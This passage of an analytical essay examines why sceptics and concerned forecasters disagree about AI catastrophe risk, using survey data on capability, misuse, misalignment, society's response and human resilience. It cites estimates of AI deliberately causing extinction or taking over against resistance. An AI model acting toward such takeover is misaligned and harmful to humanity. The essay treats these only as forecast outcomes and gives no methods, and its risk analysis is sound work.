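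A forecaster could define capability as the ability to take over the world against everyone's resistance, plus enough freedom to use it. But AI with that much power over humans is already very close to the harm. Almost everyone who agreed about capability in this sense would also agree about takeover, because the definition includes most of what they had been arguing about. Tracing their disagreement about takeover to capability would therefore explain little. Similarly, if two doctors disagree about whether a patient will die within a year, it is true but uninformative to say that they disagree about whether his heart will stop.

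Another problem is that answers to the displacement question depend on many things besides how powerful AI is. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked in a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) whether the question covers futures in which people defer to AI advisers that serve them well, or gradually turn themselves into artificial minds. Some participants in the collaboration said that displacement need not be bad.

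The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long gap between powerful AI and displacement. Some pointed to limits on capability, expecting that a few important tasks would keep needing humans long after AI could do 95% of the rest, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. Others pointed to limits on adoption, thinking that people might decide not to use powerful AI widely, or that it might cost too much. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance to a future in which someone develops powerful AI by 2100 but people don't deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned camp.

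A defender of the capability explanation could reasonably use a more demanding definition of capability than 95% of fields, but would still have a lot to explain. Suppose the threshold is AI that beats people at everything, including physical work, and that the concerned camp gives this an 80% chance by 2100 and the sceptics 20%. If both camps had the same conditional estimates of risk, the concerned camp's overall estimate could be at most four times the sceptics', leaving a factor of about 42 unexplained. For capability to explain the whole gap, the sceptics would have to give such AI less than a 0.5% chance this century.

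The question about dangerous abilities gives a similar result for individuals. Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant. In the typical pair, the sceptic, alias Blake, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.22% if evaluators found those abilities by 2030 and just under 0.2% if they didn't. Yael, the concerned participant, put it at 30.5% and 19.4%. Learning the answer would remove only about 5% of their disagreement on average. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was one of their best questions for bringing the camps together.

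Economic growth is an even less promising common cause, because expecting explosive growth can make a person either more or less worried. The camps disagreed a great deal about whether AI would produce such growth, but ten participants thought it would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought a lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that AI useful enough to transform the economy would have to be fairly controllable.

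### Where the camps changed places

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about misuse and misalignment separately, so their survey comes closer than most to a comparison of real people like Ruth and Owen. These are the median chances of several outcomes by 2100:

| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI unintentionally causes human extinction | 0.01% | 3% |
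| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Misuse of AI causes a large fall in human wellbeing | 4% | 2% |

The concerned camp gives higher estimates than the sceptics for every kind of extinction, but the ratio between their estimates falls from 600 for deliberate extinction by AI to about 17 for misuse. On the last outcome, the sceptics are more worried. A difference in beliefs about capability can't explain this reversal by itself if extinction and the last outcome both become more likely as AI improves. Disagreement about control can explain it, because people who expect AI to stay obedient have more reason to worry about how its owners will use it.

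Part of the reversal may arise because the survey defined the outcomes as mutually exclusive. But the concerned camp's medians for extinction add up to about 15%, so removing extinction from the calculation would raise the camp's 2% figure only to about 2.4%.

The camps' estimates were also closer when the survey counted more kinds of harm. For a group of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low wellbeing, the median concerned participant gave a 35% chance before 2100 and the median sceptic gave 7.6%. Over the next thousand years, the figures were 40% and 30%. Including milder harms reduced the ratio between the median estimates from about 167 to less than five, and extending the period then reduced it to 1.3. Some of the disagreement is about how soon AI will become dangerous, which fits the defence, but more of it seems to be about whether the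 danger includes extinction.

The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't tell us how much people in general disagree. Selecting people this way could also have hidden a role for beliefs about capability. All the sceptics started with very low estimates, and people whose estimates were low because they expected weak AI might have seemed less suitable for a project about the risks of powerful AI. A broader sample might include more such people.

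### What economists disagree about

Karger and colleagues measured the role of capability in forecasts of American economic growth. Their economists gave a probability to each pace of AI progress by 2030, and then forecast growth both overall and on the assumption of rapid progress. From these answers, the researchers worked out how much of the variation came from each of four sources. For growth in 2050, the results were:

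| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 75.3% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace of AI progress | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 19.4% |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI progress | 0.3% |

Only the last two rows involve disagreement between economists, and the pace of AI progress accounts for about 1.5% of it. For the other outcomes analysed in this way, including unemployment and inequality, the share was at most about 3.5%.

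The forecasts for 2030 help explain why the share is so small. The median economist expected growth of 2.0% after slow progress and 3.3% after rapid progress. If two economists accepted both figures, but one gave rapid progress a 6.7% chance and the other gave it 20%, their overall growth forecasts would differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. Economists disagreed far more about growth after rapid progress, and the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

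If risk estimates depended this weakly on beliefs about capability, those beliefs would produce almost no correlation between the estimates. In the one-factor model, if they explained 1.5% of the variance in each of two estimates, the resulting correlation would be only 0.015.

Cunningham, writing in 2025, had reached the opposite conclusion about growth: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought people differed mainly about how fast AI would improve, rather than how quickly firms would adopt it or how well it could replace human services. Cunningham and Karger et al. may both be partly right. Some people in the AI industry expect faster progress and far more growth than the typical survey respondent, so a study that mostly compares economists with one another will miss much of that disagreement.

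Economists given the same scenario may also have disagreed about capability. Each scenario combined intellectual and physical abilities, so one economist might have imagined brilliant software with clumsy robots while another imagined both advancing together. One might also have expected AI to stop at the threshold for rapid progress, and another to go far beyond it. The calculation would count any resulting differences in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because the economists' written reasons suggest that they understood the scenarios in broadly similar ways. But the scenarios end in 2030, so people who agree about AI up to then could still have different expectations for 2050.

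Catastrophes should also be more sensitive to capability than growth is. LEAP's experts expect rapid AI progress to multiply the risk of catastrophe by five, while none of the survey's main groups typically expected it to multiply growth by that much. Even so, capability might explain only a small share of the disagreement. Suppose the middle half of experts' catastrophe estimates runs from 1% to 10%. On the earlier calculation, differences over rapid progress spread the estimates only from 2.8% to 4.4%. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the range from 1% to 10%, so these differences would explain roughly 4% of the variance. The share would be higher if people's beliefs about 2030 also reflect disagreements about how capable AI will eventually become.

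### When AI progress surprised forecasters

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the predictions on them. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and specialists had given 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

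The specialists, who were more worried about AI than the superforecasters, had also expected faster progress, as we would expect if the defence is right, though they too underestimated it. The specialists' forecast gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters' forecast did. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about AI progress should, on that result alone, have become about 79% confident in the specialists.

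However, the Institute didn't find a link between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views of long-term risk. We might have expected one if the people who saw capability most clearly were also the most worried. This test is weak, because the 38 questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and green technology. For example, forecasters were too optimistic about cheap hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and we can't infer much about a person's view of AI from such mistakes. Scores on the AI questions alone would be a better test, although people who were good at forecasting AI in 2025 may not be the best at forecasting catastrophes in 2100.

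A more direct test would be whether the surprises of 2025 and 2026 moved several risk estimates together. Based on LEAP's medians, someone who raised their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 40% should raise their estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from 3.6% to 5.2%, an increase of 44%, but their forecast of cybercrime losses in 2031 by only about 9%. If both rose by the same proportion, the cause would probably be something other than a changed belief about capability.

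No published survey seems to have asked the same people for separate estimates of misuse, misalignment and structural risk before and after these surprises, so the evidence is indirect. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that LEAP's panel raised its expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026, but that impact could be good or bad. Karger and colleagues found that the February 2026 LEAP panel thought rapid progress more likely than their own participants did, yet the two groups' economic forecasts barely differed. Because the groups were made up of different people, this comparison doesn't show how anyone changed their mind, but it fits the finding that beliefs about the pace of AI progress have little effect on economic forecasts.

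An earlier surprise, the release of GPT-4, coincided with falling estimates. OpenAI released it just before Rosenberg and colleagues began their project. Over the following weeks, six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates of existential catastrophe and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected, and one of these three lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%. The sceptics' estimates didn't move in a consistent direction. Few people would have concluded from GPT-4 that AI would be less capable than they had thought, so the concerned participants must have changed their minds about something else.

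### How well society will respond

Beliefs about how society will respond may be another common cause. When the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues assumed practical efforts to reduce AI risks, their estimates of catastrophe from misalignment fell by roughly half, and their estimates of catastrophe from competition between developers or states fell by more than half.

These reductions are smaller than the fivefold effect of rapid progress in LEAP, but the two effects could combine. If rapid progress multiplies a risk by five and a poor response multiplies it by two and a half, someone who expects both will have an estimate 12.5 times as high as someone who expects neither. That is much closer to the gap between Ruth and Owen than the effect of capability alone. The comparison is only illustrative, because Saeri and colleagues used a far lower threshold for a catastrophe and looked only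 five years ahead.

Someone can expect society to respond well to AI's dangers and still expect AI to do serious harm. LEAP asked for the chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. But in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had been much less worried than specialists about extinction from AI. Someone who thinks that societies learn from disasters could reasonably expect a serious accident but consider a catastrophe unlikely, because the accident would lead to better protection. LEAP's forecasters disagreed about whether warning events would bring protective laws before AI could kill 10% of humanity.

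The concerned participants disagreed in similar ways in 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to suppose that AI systems would kill people in two separate incidents by 2030, with more deaths in the second. Under that assumption, one participant put the chance of existential catastrophe at 90% and another at 6%. When the group spent ten minutes on this question, the incidents seemed to them like one of the worst possible signs. After about an hour, the median participant thought the incidents would make an existential catastrophe less likely, but the answers varied too widely for the median to mean much.

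Capability also affects how society responds to AI. Optimists and pessimists in LEAP agreed that faster progress leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt, which is one reason their risk estimates are higher in the rapid scenario. But alarming progress can also make governments act sooner. The median expert in LEAP gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as restricting an initial release because the models were already out, but it was a quick reaction to capable AI. Someone who expects more reactions like it might raise their forecast of capability and leave their risk estimates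 almost unchanged.

People also disagree about how many things have to go wrong. Several sceptics in the 2023 project thought of extinction as the end of a long chain of uncertain events. If four steps each have a 30% chance given the ones before, the chance of all four happening is less than 1%. Some concerned participants thought instead that survival requires many things to go right. If four safeguards must all work and each has an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones do, the chance that at least one fails is about 59%. Either way of thinking can push estimates for several new technologies in the same direction, whatever a person believes about their capabilities. This difference is harder to call a reasonable common cause, because people can describe the same future either way.

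A belief in human resilience is easier to defend with evidence. Many sceptics argued that even advanced AI would find it extremely difficult to kill everyone, since some people live in very remote places. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median sceptic's estimate was 1%, about eight times the sceptics' figure for existential catastrophe. The concerned camp's median was 32%, only 1.6 times its figure for existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks humans are hard to wipe out should give low estimates for extinction from AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics alike. That could help explain why estimates for these dangers were correlated in the tournament. If so, the correlation should weaken when people forecast disasters that leave most of humanity alive.
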